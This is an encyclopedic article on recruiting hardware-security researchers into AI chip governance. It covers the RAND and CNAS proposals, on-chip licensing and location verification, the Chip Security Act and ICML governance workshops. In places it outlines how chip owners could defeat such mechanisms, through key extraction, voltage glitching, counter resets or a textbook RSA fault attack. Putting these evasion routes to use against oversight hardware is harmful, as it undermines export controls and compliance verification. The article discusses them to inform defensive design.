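# Efforts to recruit hardware-security researchers into AI governance

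## What hardware-security researchers do and why AI governance wants them

Hardware security studies attacks on chips and circuit boards, and defences against them. For decades its typical subjects were bank cards, phone SIMs, pay-television decoders and the sealed boxes in which banks keep cryptographic keys. Since 2023, think tanks, research institutes and philanthropic funders that work on AI governance have been asking for the field's help. AI governance means the laws, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. These organisations want AI chips that could prove where they are, what they compute and whether their owners follow agreed rules.

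Such a feature is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM). The term covers features of AI hardware, and of the software that runs on it, that verify or enforce rules about how the hardware is used. Policy researchers can describe what a HEM should do, but judging whether it would withstand an owner with a laboratory and a reason to cheat takes expertise in hardware security.

### What the field studies

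*Hardware Security* (Verbauwhede, 2021), a peer-reviewed introduction to the field, states that standardised ciphers now resist mathematical attack very well and that the weakness is mostly in the chip or program that runs them.

One way to extract secrets from a chip is through a side channel, which is information that leaks through physical effects of computing, such as power draw, timing or electromagnetic emissions. If a chip processes a secret key bit by bit and does slightly more work whenever the bit is a 1, an attacker with a probe on the power supply can read the key from a recording of the power draw. If the difference is too faint for that, the attacker collects more recordings (a few tens against an unprotected design, up to millions against a protected one) and uses statistics to test guesses at small pieces of the key. The chip runs normally throughout, so the attack doesn't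 trigger its alarms.

Fault attacks are more active. The attacker disturbs the chip, say with a glitch in its clock or voltage, and studies the resulting errors. A famous example is an attack on RSA, a common scheme for digital signatures. To save time, many chips compute an RSA signature separately modulo two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and then combine the halves. If a glitch corrupts only the *q* half, the faulty signature *s′* still agrees with the correct signature *s* modulo *p*. So *p* divides *s* − *s′*, and the greatest common divisor of *s* − *s′* and the public number *N* = *pq* is *p*, which means a single glitch can reveal the signing key. Nearly every AI governance proposal has a chip sign statements with a key that the chip's owner must never obtain, so attacks of this kind threaten these proposals directly.

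Other researchers work on physical tampering. Tamper-evident hardware keeps visible traces of interference, as a broken seal does, while tamper-responsive hardware reacts to it, for example by erasing its keys. FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, sets four levels of protection. Level 1 has no physical requirements, level 2 requires tamper evidence, and level 3 adds resistance, such as coatings or dense metal layers that make probing difficult. Level 4 equipment must be able to work in unguarded places. An early IBM product, the 4758, put a small computer with its own memory and battery inside a protected box and reached level 4 of the standard's previous version.

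A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations yield a secret key that is very hard to copy. The device derives the key again each time it needs it, so there is no stored copy to steal. Readings of the same PUF can differ by up to 20%, so designers have to add error correction to get a stable key.

Hardware-security researchers also build the features that determine which software to trust. Secure boot checks the signature on each piece of start-up software before running it. This chain of checks starts with a hardware root of trust, which IEEE's *Hardware security* describes as a small block of unchangeable code and keys. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep its code and data out of reach of the machine's operator. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about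 its identity, its state or the work it has done.

### Why AI chips attract governance proposals

Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send across borders, but a chip is a physical object that only one company can have at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) adds that a handful of firms dominate the supply: TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in design, and ASML and a few others in manufacturing equipment. As of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end data-centre AI chip, so a rule for those chips would leave phones, cars and nearly all other electronics unaffected.

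The United States also needs this help to enforce its export restrictions on advanced AI chips, which smugglers get around. Chips that reliably reported their location would let an honest buyer show that it still had them. In the longer term, rival governments that agreed to limit AI training would want evidence that the other side was complying.

Most chip security protects the user of a device from somebody else. With a HEM, the user may be the attacker, and has physical access to the chip for years. Designers of smart cards and pay-television systems know this problem well, which is a good reason to recruit them in particular, but their methods don't transfer easily to AI chips. A smart card uses very little power, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and often combines several pieces of silicon in one package. An enclosure that resists drilling may also trap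 heat, and technicians need some way to replace parts that fail. Even if each chip's tamper sensor gave a false alarm only once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost three false alarms a day.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that the trusted execution environments (TEEs) now on sale do not defend against an untrusted, unsupervised operator. Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published proposals for hardware governance mechanisms in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* suggested that academic and commercial hardware-security labs could take on some of the enclosure work.

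Some of the people the recruiters approach will also have doubts about the purpose. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip with a back door for government agencies. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption. O'Gara and colleagues expect researchers to be sceptical of similar-sounding proposals, and they recommend open designs, narrow reporting and limits on what any single government can change.

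### The four mechanisms that recur

Location verification lets an outside party, such as an export-control agency, check where a chip is. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the region. Delaying the replies only makes the chip look farther away, but an owner can defeat the scheme by extracting the key and loading it onto a second device in a permitted country.

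Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it holds a valid licence, a signed digital file that permits a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, and the owner needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Each licence can carry the chip's own ID and a serial number, so that the owner cannot share or reuse it. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

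Verifying a cluster's configuration shows which chips, and how many, work together over fast connections. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in close communication, and without this check a developer could report on only half a cluster. The same technology could also limit how many chips work together, either by sealing them into a fixed group with only slow links to the outside or by capping how many others each chip can connect to. An owner who compromised a few chips might still use them as a bridge between clusters that look separate.

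Workload attestation produces signed evidence about what the chips computed. The evidence may be coarse, such as a count of operations, or detailed enough to show that a developer ran a particular safety test or left a particular dataset out of training. Developers could distort the measurements by running irrelevant computation, or split a training run between data centres so that no one sees the total.

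All of these need a private key that the owner cannot read, and most also need a meter, a memory or a clock that the owner cannot reset. These shared requirements explain the interest in general-purpose designs such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which an auditable processor in a tamper-protected enclosure would check a chip's use against rules that can change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later ran a $4.1 million grant round for flexHEG.

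### Shavit's proposal of March 2023

An unusually detailed early design came from Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how governments could enforce rules on large training runs at home and how countries could check one another's compliance. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022.)

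In this scheme, a chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer keeps a training transcript containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of chip owners and retrieves their snapshots. The developer must then provide a transcript that leads to those weights, which the inspector can test by repeating parts of the training.

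Random sampling keeps inspection affordable. If a forbidden run used a fraction *f* of the registered chips, and each of those logged a snapshot, an inspector who examines *n* chips at random has roughly a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of missing the run. Inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching a run that used 1% of them, and a run that used 0.1% requires about 3,000 inspections for the same chance. The calculation fails if chips are missing from the register, so Shavit's design also tracks chips through the supply chain.

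Checking a transcript is largely a machine-learning problem, and Shavit treated it as a variant of an existing problem called "proof of learning". But the scheme works only if the chip's owner can't replace the firmware or return to an older version, erase or forge the log, or copy the key that identifies the chip. Inspectors must also be able to tell an untouched chip from one that has been tampered with. Shavit needed hardware specialists for these parts. How much they would have to build depends on the inspections. If inspectors visit regularly, good tamper evidence may be enough, but an agreement without visits would need chips that can resist tampering on their own.

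### From policy reports to peer-reviewed hardware papers

Attendance at a workshop or the size of a grant round gives little idea of how much hardware research followed. Publications are more informative, provided one keeps different kinds apart. In rough order of how much new technical evidence they carry and how closely specialists have checked it, they are:

1. A policy report, which argues that a mechanism is desirable and probably feasible, usually for officials and without experiments.
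2. A research agenda or survey, which sets out open problems or reviews existing methods for other researchers.
3. A preprint with measurements or a prototype, whose authors built or tested something and posted the results before peer review, or without it.
4. A workshop paper, which reviewers accepted for a small meeting, often after a lighter review than a main conference would give.
5. A paper at an archival hardware or security venue, meaning a journal or conference of the hardware-security, computer-architecture or computer-security field that publishes fully peer-reviewed papers.

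The order is least reliable in the middle, where a preprint with a working prototype can be more useful to an engineer than a short workshop paper without one.

In these fields conferences carry much of the prestige that journals have elsewhere. The main ones are:

| Venue | Full name | Field |
|---|---|---|
| CHES | Conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems | Hardware security |
| HOST | Hardware Oriented Security and Trust | Hardware security |
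| USENIX Security | USENIX Security Symposium | Computer security |
| IEEE S&P | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Computer security |
| CCS | ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security | Computer security |
| NDSS | Network and Distributed System Security Symposium | Computer security |
| ISCA | International Symposium on Computer Architecture | Computer architecture |
| MICRO | International Symposium on Microarchitecture | Computer architecture |
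| DAC | Design Automation Conference | Chip-design tools |

Top Picks (2019), a workshop that honours outstanding hardware-security papers, took its candidates from a list that included all nine. Small meetings are often held alongside large ones, which can mislead an outsider. ASHES, for instance, is a hardware-security workshop held alongside CCS, and a paper there counts as a workshop paper, not a CCS paper. The distinction matters to academics because hiring and promotion depend heavily on papers at the main venues. A governance project that can't lead to such a paper has to offer them something else.

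Publication is only one measure of success in hardware security. Top Picks (2025) required nominees to use one of their two pages to argue that their paper would influence other researchers or industry. A HEM effort might likewise succeed through a prototype that other engineers can attack, a feature that a chipmaker ships, or a clause in a law.

The closest this work has come to law is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 that would require ways to verify the location of exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker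 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

By then the bill was one of three chip measures lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip restrictions for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

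Even if the Chip Security Act passes, hardware-security researchers may not deserve much of the credit. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would count periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department would choose among the options, and its first requirement would cover only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. That favours a location check chipmakers can deliver in a software update over a stronger enclosure that is still in a university laboratory.

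## The RAND and CNAS reports of January 2024 and RAND's expert workshop

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips and asked for comments on technical features that might make some of those chips safe enough to sell. RAND and CNAS each published proposals in January 2024. RAND's working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, was written by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its stated aim, given in the subtitle, was technical solutions that would exempt chips from two categories of the export rules. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* and took the department's request as a sign of official interest. Both teams wrote mainly with export policy in mind, and any appeal they made to hardware-security researchers was indirect.

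### RAND's offline licences and fixed sets

In RAND's version of offline licensing, a chip whose licence runs out slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms. A smuggler would then need 100 unlicensed chips to match one licensed chip, while an honest owner whose renewal came late would have a machine that still responds.

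The H100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip, already had much of what the scheme needs. It has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic over its links, and a licence could cap one of them if designers added some logic to enforce the limit. It also has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot, and a trusted execution environment whose attestation reports another processor can check.

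The problem is that Nvidia built these features for purposes other than enforcing licences. The counters are for debugging, as Ansari points out, and anyone who controls the firmware can get at them. The security features protect cloud customers who share a machine, and the RAND team acknowledged that they don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. An owner who wanted more computing than the licence allowed could try to reset the counter, or apply a voltage glitch when the chip checks the licence. Ansari thinks well-funded groups could produce such glitches with equipment already on the market.

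RAND's other main proposal, the "fixed set", would confine fast communication to a pod, a group of chips authorised in advance. A buyer could still do ordinary work on one pod but would struggle to join many pods into a cluster for frontier training. The Commerce Department's request for comments had suggested a similar restriction, limiting communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Nvidia's NVLink already provides the fast links within a pod, but no chip enforces the limit on communication outside it.

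The right limit is hard to choose, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, which would take 20 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte per second. Conventional training exchanges updates of about that size at every step, often every few seconds, so the limit would slow it severely. But INTELLECT-1 was trained across distant sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and at that interval a 20-second wait would add less than 1% to the training time. With a trillion parameters, the same transfer would take about 33 minutes over one link, which would slow training substantially unless the chips in a pod divided the transfer among their separate links.

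Ansari found no published analysis of which threshold would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. Ansari considers on-chip versions of the limit speculative.

### CNAS's security module

Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted one piece of hardware that could support many rules. In their design, every high-performance data-centre AI chip has a hardened security module. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, if the rules require one, that the chip has a current operating licence. If any check fails, the module stops the chip from working. The firmware must be up to date because owners could otherwise keep an old version with a known flaw and exploit it to evade the rules.

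The manufacturer or a regulator would renew each licence periodically, and could refuse if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or declined a legally required check. CNAS called this check "verification", and it amounts to workload attestation by the chip's trusted execution environment (TEE). CNAS argued that neither licensing nor verification needs secret monitoring or a back door.

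Most of the technology needed for on-chip governance is already in use. iPhones refuse unauthorised applications, Google remotely checks that chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS thought that moderate effort could add the missing functions, and saw physical security as the main technical challenge.

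How much physical security a chip needs depends on its owner. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a mechanism, even a company dodging a regulation. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper evidence backed by inspections can deter an owner who cheats covertly, but not one who no longer cares what inspectors find, such as a government that has abandoned an agreement.

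Ansari instead sorts adversaries by their resources. Companies mostly attack firmware and licence logic, well-funded non-state groups can also use side-channel and glitching attacks, and states can rewire individual chips with a focused ion beam. Both divisions are useful, since a state with an excellent laboratory may still want to hide its cheating. Expensive attacks on thousands of separate chips look unattractive to such a state, and Ansari worries more about a back door that it inserts during design or manufacturing. That back door would affect a whole production run, and a stronger enclosure wouldn't protect against it.

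The CNAS plan covered these settings in stages. Chip companies would begin with firmware updates that put an early form of licence on chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion. They would then make the hardware tamper-evident, and in later generations work towards "tamper-proofing" to reduce the need for inspections. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of serious work to achieve adequate hardware security.

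### What the authors asked for, and who they were

CNAS expected chip companies to do the large majority of the research, and it proposed to reward them with market access. Under "advance export market commitments", the Commerce Department would promise companies benefits, such as easier licences for lower-risk customers in China, if they installed a specified set of security features. This would cost the government no research money.

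CNAS also wanted the White House to set up a working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a technical panel from industry and academia. NIST would work with the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the defence research agency DARPA and other funders to commission projects outside the large firms, such as the enclosure work for hardware-security labs. CNAS also asked the US cybersecurity agency to pay people who found flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of AI chips already on sale.

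The prize was probably the best of these offers for an academic. Breaking a commercial product is a common way to get a good paper in hardware security, and a researcher can often do it without the manufacturer's help. Developing an enclosure for a chip that draws hundreds of watts takes longer and depends on packaging details that chip companies tend not to share.

At least in the passages Ansari quotes, Kulp and colleagues made a more general call for research into keeping mechanisms secure when an adversary physically holds the chip. That describes the problem fairly, but a laboratory would need a much narrower question to plan an experiment.

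The authors included both technical and policy people. Daniel Gonzales, RAND's second author, has a doctorate in theoretical physics from MIT and studies technology and policy questions for government agencies, according to RAND's *Daniel Gonzales*. Two other RAND authors had policy publications: Lennart Heim has written about cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, and Michael Vermeer about historical analogues for AI governance. Of the CNAS authors, Fist had co-written a 2023 report on chip smuggling, and Aarne later co-wrote technical proposals on location verification and flexHEG. These policy reports and preprints show more technical knowledge than the label "policy researcher" suggests, but they are not the work of people who attack or build secure chips for a living.

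### The workshop of April 2024

In April 2024, RAND put the ideas to 13 outside experts from the AI and chip industries, civil society and government at a virtual workshop. The experts worked through three activities on four mechanisms. RAND published the proceedings in June 2025.

That list of sectors does not include universities. Some of the chip-industry participants may well have been hardware-security engineers, who know things about their companies' products that no academic can find out. But they are seldom free to publish what they know, and their employers decide what they work on next. An academic group can turn a workshop question into a doctoral project. If RAND hoped to start new public research, it had invited few people in a position to do it.

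The proceedings belong with the policy reports because they are a think-tank publication about a meeting, not peer-reviewed papers by the participants.

### The follow-up in Washington

In December 2024, CNAS made a more detailed request to the government in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri (CNAS, 2024). They argued that export controls on chips were hard to enforce, easy to evade through shell companies, and at risk of becoming too burdensome for honest exporters. CNAS (2024) recommended direct research funding and public-private partnerships, and named the National Semiconductor Technology Center, DARPA, NIST and the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons as possible funders. It also repeated the offer of market access in a simpler form, in which the Commerce Department would define a set of security and governance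 features and exempt exported hardware that had them from new restrictions.

The list of funders was sensible for chip research, but it connected the think tank to researchers only indirectly. A professor who liked the paper would still have had to wait for an agency to open a programme.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, held a conference for technical people in Washington on 31 May and 1 June 2025 with CNAS, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) lists the organisers' aims as inspiring technical professionals, building networks in technical AI governance and prompting work on its pressing problems. The programme covered HEMs as well as export controls, the security of data centres and model weights, model evaluations, defence and energy. A chip-security researcher could have learned a good deal about policy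 there and met people who wanted their help, but would have found few colleagues from their own field if the audience was as broad as the programme.

### The effect on Congress

Policy work drew on the think tanks' ideas more than laboratory research did. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, would put tighter controls only on less secure chips. Its examples of acceptable security features include both RAND mechanisms: selling chips in fixed sets, and using offline licences to enforce limits on who may use the chips and where.

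The Chip Security Act shares the premise that exported chips should come with some way to check what happened to them. It relies on mandates where CNAS had proposed rewards, and it requires less. Under the House committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require mechanisms that show whether a chip has been illegally diverted. That requirement does not include making chips slow down without a licence or limit their connections to other chips. According to Newsroom America, the act as drafted would accept statements from companies as well as inspections and location signals.

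Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which gives owners time to move incriminating equipment. This matters for the covert cheat CNAS describes, because tamper evidence deters only owners who can't be sure of hiding it before the inspector arrives. Rehman also notes that the original bill of May 2025 had shorter deadlines, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them.

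As of 8 December 2026 the Chip Security Act had not become law, but Congress was close to voting on chip restrictions. On 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is also among the three if these are the same bills that lawmakers were considering in November. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

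It's hard to say how much of this the reports caused. They gave lawmakers a vocabulary and some reason to think the technology was feasible, and CNAS had tied on-chip mechanisms to smuggling from the start. But Congress also had its own reasons to act. Shepardson and Freifeld link the recent momentum to lawmakers' scrutiny of China's access to chips after revelations about a personal relationship between Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

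### Who wrote the literature

Ansari, who works in a school of computing and engineering at the University of Chester, blames the gap between proposals and hardware on who writes the literature. According to the survey, the governance literature on these mechanisms is "almost entirely written by policy researchers, legal scholars, and political scientists" who don't engage with the technology in detail. Engineers who study secure hardware rarely consider governance.

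The survey's own ratings do support the idea of a gap. They run from "currently deployable", for systems that exist at least as functional prototypes, down to "speculative", for concepts with no clear route to a working device. The mechanisms that RAND and CNAS favoured come out as follows:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Equipment that fakes a location at scale |
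| Attestation | Near-term on existing commercial features; needs research to resist states | Attackers who hold the chip |
| On-chip metering of computation | Needs research | Existing counters do not resist tampering |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Needs research | Years of design and replacement of older chips |
| Fixed sets enforced on the chip | Speculative | Training methods that need little communication |

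These ratings are one author's reading of published work, without an expert panel or new tests. They also rely on the literature that Ansari criticises. The description of the H100's counters and security features comes largely from RAND, and the development time of 18 months to four years comes from CNAS, which allowed another four years for the new chips to become widespread. On those estimates, if work began in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking, which makes such rules enforceable, could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

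The claim is too strong as a statement about people's disciplines. Gonzales is a physicist by training, and Shavit was a computer scientist when he proposed inspecting training runs. A work by James Petrie in the survey's bibliography specifies an off-switch for AI chips down to the approximate number of logic gates. The survey also leaves out the 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues, even though it falls within the period Ansari reviewed. That paper's authors include several hardware-security academics and Kulp, the lead author of RAND's report.

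Only three of the 49 entries in the bibliography are about hardware security itself: an industry consortium's analysis of confidential computing and two studies of flaws in trusted execution environments. None of the three is about AI governance. The people writing about governance often had technical training, but very few had made a career of attacking or protecting chips.

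## The open-problems agenda for technical AI governance and its ICML workshops

RAND and CNAS had written mainly for officials. In July 2024, Reuel, Bucknall and 31 co-authors published *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* for people who might do the research or fund it. The paper catalogues unsolved problems in technical AI governance, which it defines as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work might show where rules are needed, test whether a proposed rule would work, or provide the means of enforcing it, as HEMs are meant to do.

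### How the agenda sorts problems, and who wrote it

The catalogue is a grid. One axis lists what a rule can apply to: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and the deployment of finished systems. The other lists six capacities a regulator might need: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning goals into standards and working practice) and ecosystem monitoring (following trends across the industry). Most of the hardware problems concern computing power. Classifying workloads comes under assessment, checking a developer's claims about them under verification, and protecting the chips under security. A table points hardware engineers to the relevant entries, so they can skip those on training data and model evaluations.

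The grid is organized around a regulator's needs, so it can split up what a laboratory would treat as one experiment. For example, a recording of a GPU's power draw falls under three headings because it might reveal that the chip is training a model, support or contradict the owner's report, and leak a trade secret.

Anka Reuel was at Stanford University, and Ben Bucknall did the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain. The other authors included Aarne and Fist of the CNAS report and Heim of the RAND report. Most of the rest came from machine learning, computer science or policy, and none of the 33 appears to work mainly in hardware security. According to a note on the first page, only Reuel and Bucknall necessarily endorse the whole paper, so a well-known co-author's name doesn't show that they endorse the passages on chips.

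*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the final version of the agenda in April 2025. Hardware-security researchers don't usually read or publish in that journal.

### Verifying what a cluster computed

A regulator enforcing a rule about large training runs needs to know how much computation a run used, but the developer doesn't want to reveal the model or the data. Reuel and Bucknall list verifying workloads under these conditions as an open problem. They also want methods for distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work.

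A hardware laboratory would have to do a good deal of work before it could start on this problem. The problem statement outlines the adversary, a developer who under-reports training or disguises it as something else, but doesn't specify whether that developer can only change software or can also rewire the servers. Those cases call for different defences. It also doesn't specify a particular chip, or what error rate would count as success.

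Even an error rate that would be respectable in a machine-learning paper could produce many false alarms. If a classifier checked each of 10,000 chips once an hour and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent readings, inspectors would get 100 false alarms an hour. Since a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, they could perhaps ignore any alarm that didn't persist across many chips. Researchers can't say how accurate the classifier must be until somebody decides whether inspectors may do that.

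Side-channel specialists have much of the right experience, though the roles are reversed, since here the inspector reads the chip's power draw and the owner tries to disguise it. Gabriel Kulp, the lead author of RAND's report, and Amir Nuriyev discussed early work on these power signatures at a verification workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). External sensors give a noisy, coarse picture, but the lack of detail can help when countries fear exposing commercial secrets. With these sensors, inspectors also don't have to rely entirely on reports from chips inside a data centre that the adversary controls.

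### Trusted execution environments on AI accelerators

Security researchers have attacked the TEEs in ordinary processors for years. TEEs on AI accelerators are much newer, and when Reuel and Bucknall wrote, independent researchers had hardly tested them. Ansari considers Nvidia's version on the H100 the most relevant to governance, because it is on the accelerator itself and not just on the processor beside it.

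Of the agenda's hardware problems, this is the one a laboratory could most readily start on. The device is on sale, the manufacturer has said what it is supposed to protect, and researchers in the field would recognise a successful attack. The research community also rewards such attacks. For example, BadRAM, which attacks TEEs through a computer's memory, appeared at IEEE S&P in May 2025.

The threat model, the list of things an attacker can do, remains unsettled. Nvidia designed its protection for cloud customers, so if a laboratory opened up an H100 and extracted its key, the company might reply that physical attacks were out of scope. The result would still be decisive for a treaty inspector. An agenda could help by stating the inspector's threat model in full, including the attacker's equipment, time and number of spare chips. Authors could then point to it if reviewers questioned the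 relevance of a physical attack.

Ansari also raises a problem that a break-in test wouldn't reveal. Some cryptographic functions are built into the hardware, so if one becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the chip. That is awkward for an agreement meant to outlast one generation of chips.

Part of the agenda has become outdated since 2024. Independent researchers have begun to examine Nvidia's system and, in the case of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reported their findings to the company. Support for several chips at once has also improved. Documentation from Intel (2026) lists multi-GPU attestation for both the H100 and the newer B200. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, however, current versions are still typically impractical for large-scale work on frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 2 terabytes of weights would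 fill 25 of them, and the protection would have to cover the traffic between the chips as well as each chip.

### Anti-tamper hardware for hot, dense chips

Reuel and Bucknall include anti-tamper hardware suited to AI accelerators among their open problems because accelerators draw far more power than the sealed boxes that banks use for their cryptographic keys. Those boxes typically draw a few tens of watts, while an H100 can draw 700 watts and a server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts.

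The adversary is clearer for tampering than for workload verification, because a tamperer has tools and physical access to the device. The class of target devices is also defined. A laboratory would still have to choose where to put the protected boundary. Sealing the chip's package would protect the connections between the processor and its memory, but only the manufacturers could do it. An outside group could build a box around a whole server, but the box would need openings for coolant pipes and for power and network cables, and an attacker could target each one.

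Researchers also need a definition of success. The FIPS levels are a start, but they weren't written for 10-kilowatt servers. A usable specification might set the smallest hole the enclosure must detect, the number of false alarms allowed per year and the highest chip temperature at full load. A group could then do much of the early work with an electric heater in place of an expensive accelerator. Without these limits, nobody can tell whether one team's excellent sensor would work with another team's excellent cooling design.

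### The Vancouver workshop of July 2025

Reuel, Bucknall and Lisa Soder, a policy researcher at the European think tank interface, were among eight organisers of a workshop where researchers could present work on the agenda's problems. It was held in Vancouver on 19 July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the leading conferences in the field.

In their call, the organisers said that technical AI governance lacked venues for scholarly work. According to ICML, they promised that both technical and policy specialists would review each submission. This was sensible because a paper in this field may propose a neat mechanism that serves no rule, or support a popular rule that no workable mechanism can implement. But technical specialists at a machine-learning workshop are likely to specialise in machine learning, and a paper on voltage glitches would need a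 reviewer who could judge the experiment.

In *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*, Soder announced that AI researchers would meet representatives of government AI bodies from the United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union. Meeting these representatives would be useful for hardware researchers, whose results they might one day use. Soder did not mention chip companies or hardware-security laboratories in the announcement.

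The programme for ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) lists 27 papers, five as short talks and 22 as posters. At least two dealt directly with hardware mechanisms. One, by O'Gara and colleagues, drew on an expert workshop and set out open questions. Only the second contained a prototype.

That prototype came from computer-security researchers at the University of Cambridge. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an auditor to test a model when neither the auditor nor the model's owner trusts the other. The owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to do the same with the test questions so that nobody can train on them. Both put their material into a TEE, which runs the test and signs the result. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that passed. The team showed that this was feasible for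 typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta.

This is good evidence that governance problems can attract security researchers, and Schnabl and colleagues presented their work as an answer to verification challenges from recent governance proposals. But their scheme is built on a TEE, and they acknowledged that it still requires trusting the hardware manufacturers. Their work doesn't address the problem, raised in the agenda, that too few people have tried to break TEEs on accelerators.

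Other contributions were much earlier in development. Members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, presented *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper on how governments could halt dangerous AI work. In an accompanying note, they described its ideas as "relatively nascent" and hoped it would be a starting point for others.

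### The Seoul workshop of July 2026

The second edition, in Seoul, added "Research" to the name and became known as TAIGR. It was one of 44 workshops that ICML scheduled for 10 and 11 July 2026. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei gave evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples of technical AI governance. Their examples don't include chips, though their definition is broad enough to cover them. They also wrote that, despite growing interest, the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue for sharing research".

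ICML's page for the Seoul workshop doesn't give the number of accepted papers, so there is no share to compare with Vancouver's 7%. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers six papers from its own team. Three propose or test ways to check how chips are used, and two of those report experiments. MIRI has a strong interest in verifying international agreements, so the share for the whole workshop was probably lower.

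Naci Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), one of the experimental papers, won a best paper award. It starts from the problem that rerunning a model to check a computation may not reproduce the first result exactly. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition can change the answer, and different chips and settings use different orders. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

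If an auditor accepted answers that were only close, a cheating owner could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya showed that the GPU's rounding is predictable if the auditor knows the details of the owner's set-up. Software that simulates the GPU can then reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware. A hardware laboratory could build on this result because an exact match of every bit is an unusually clear measure of success. A match doesn't show that the owner has handed over every input, or that no other chips are running elsewhere.

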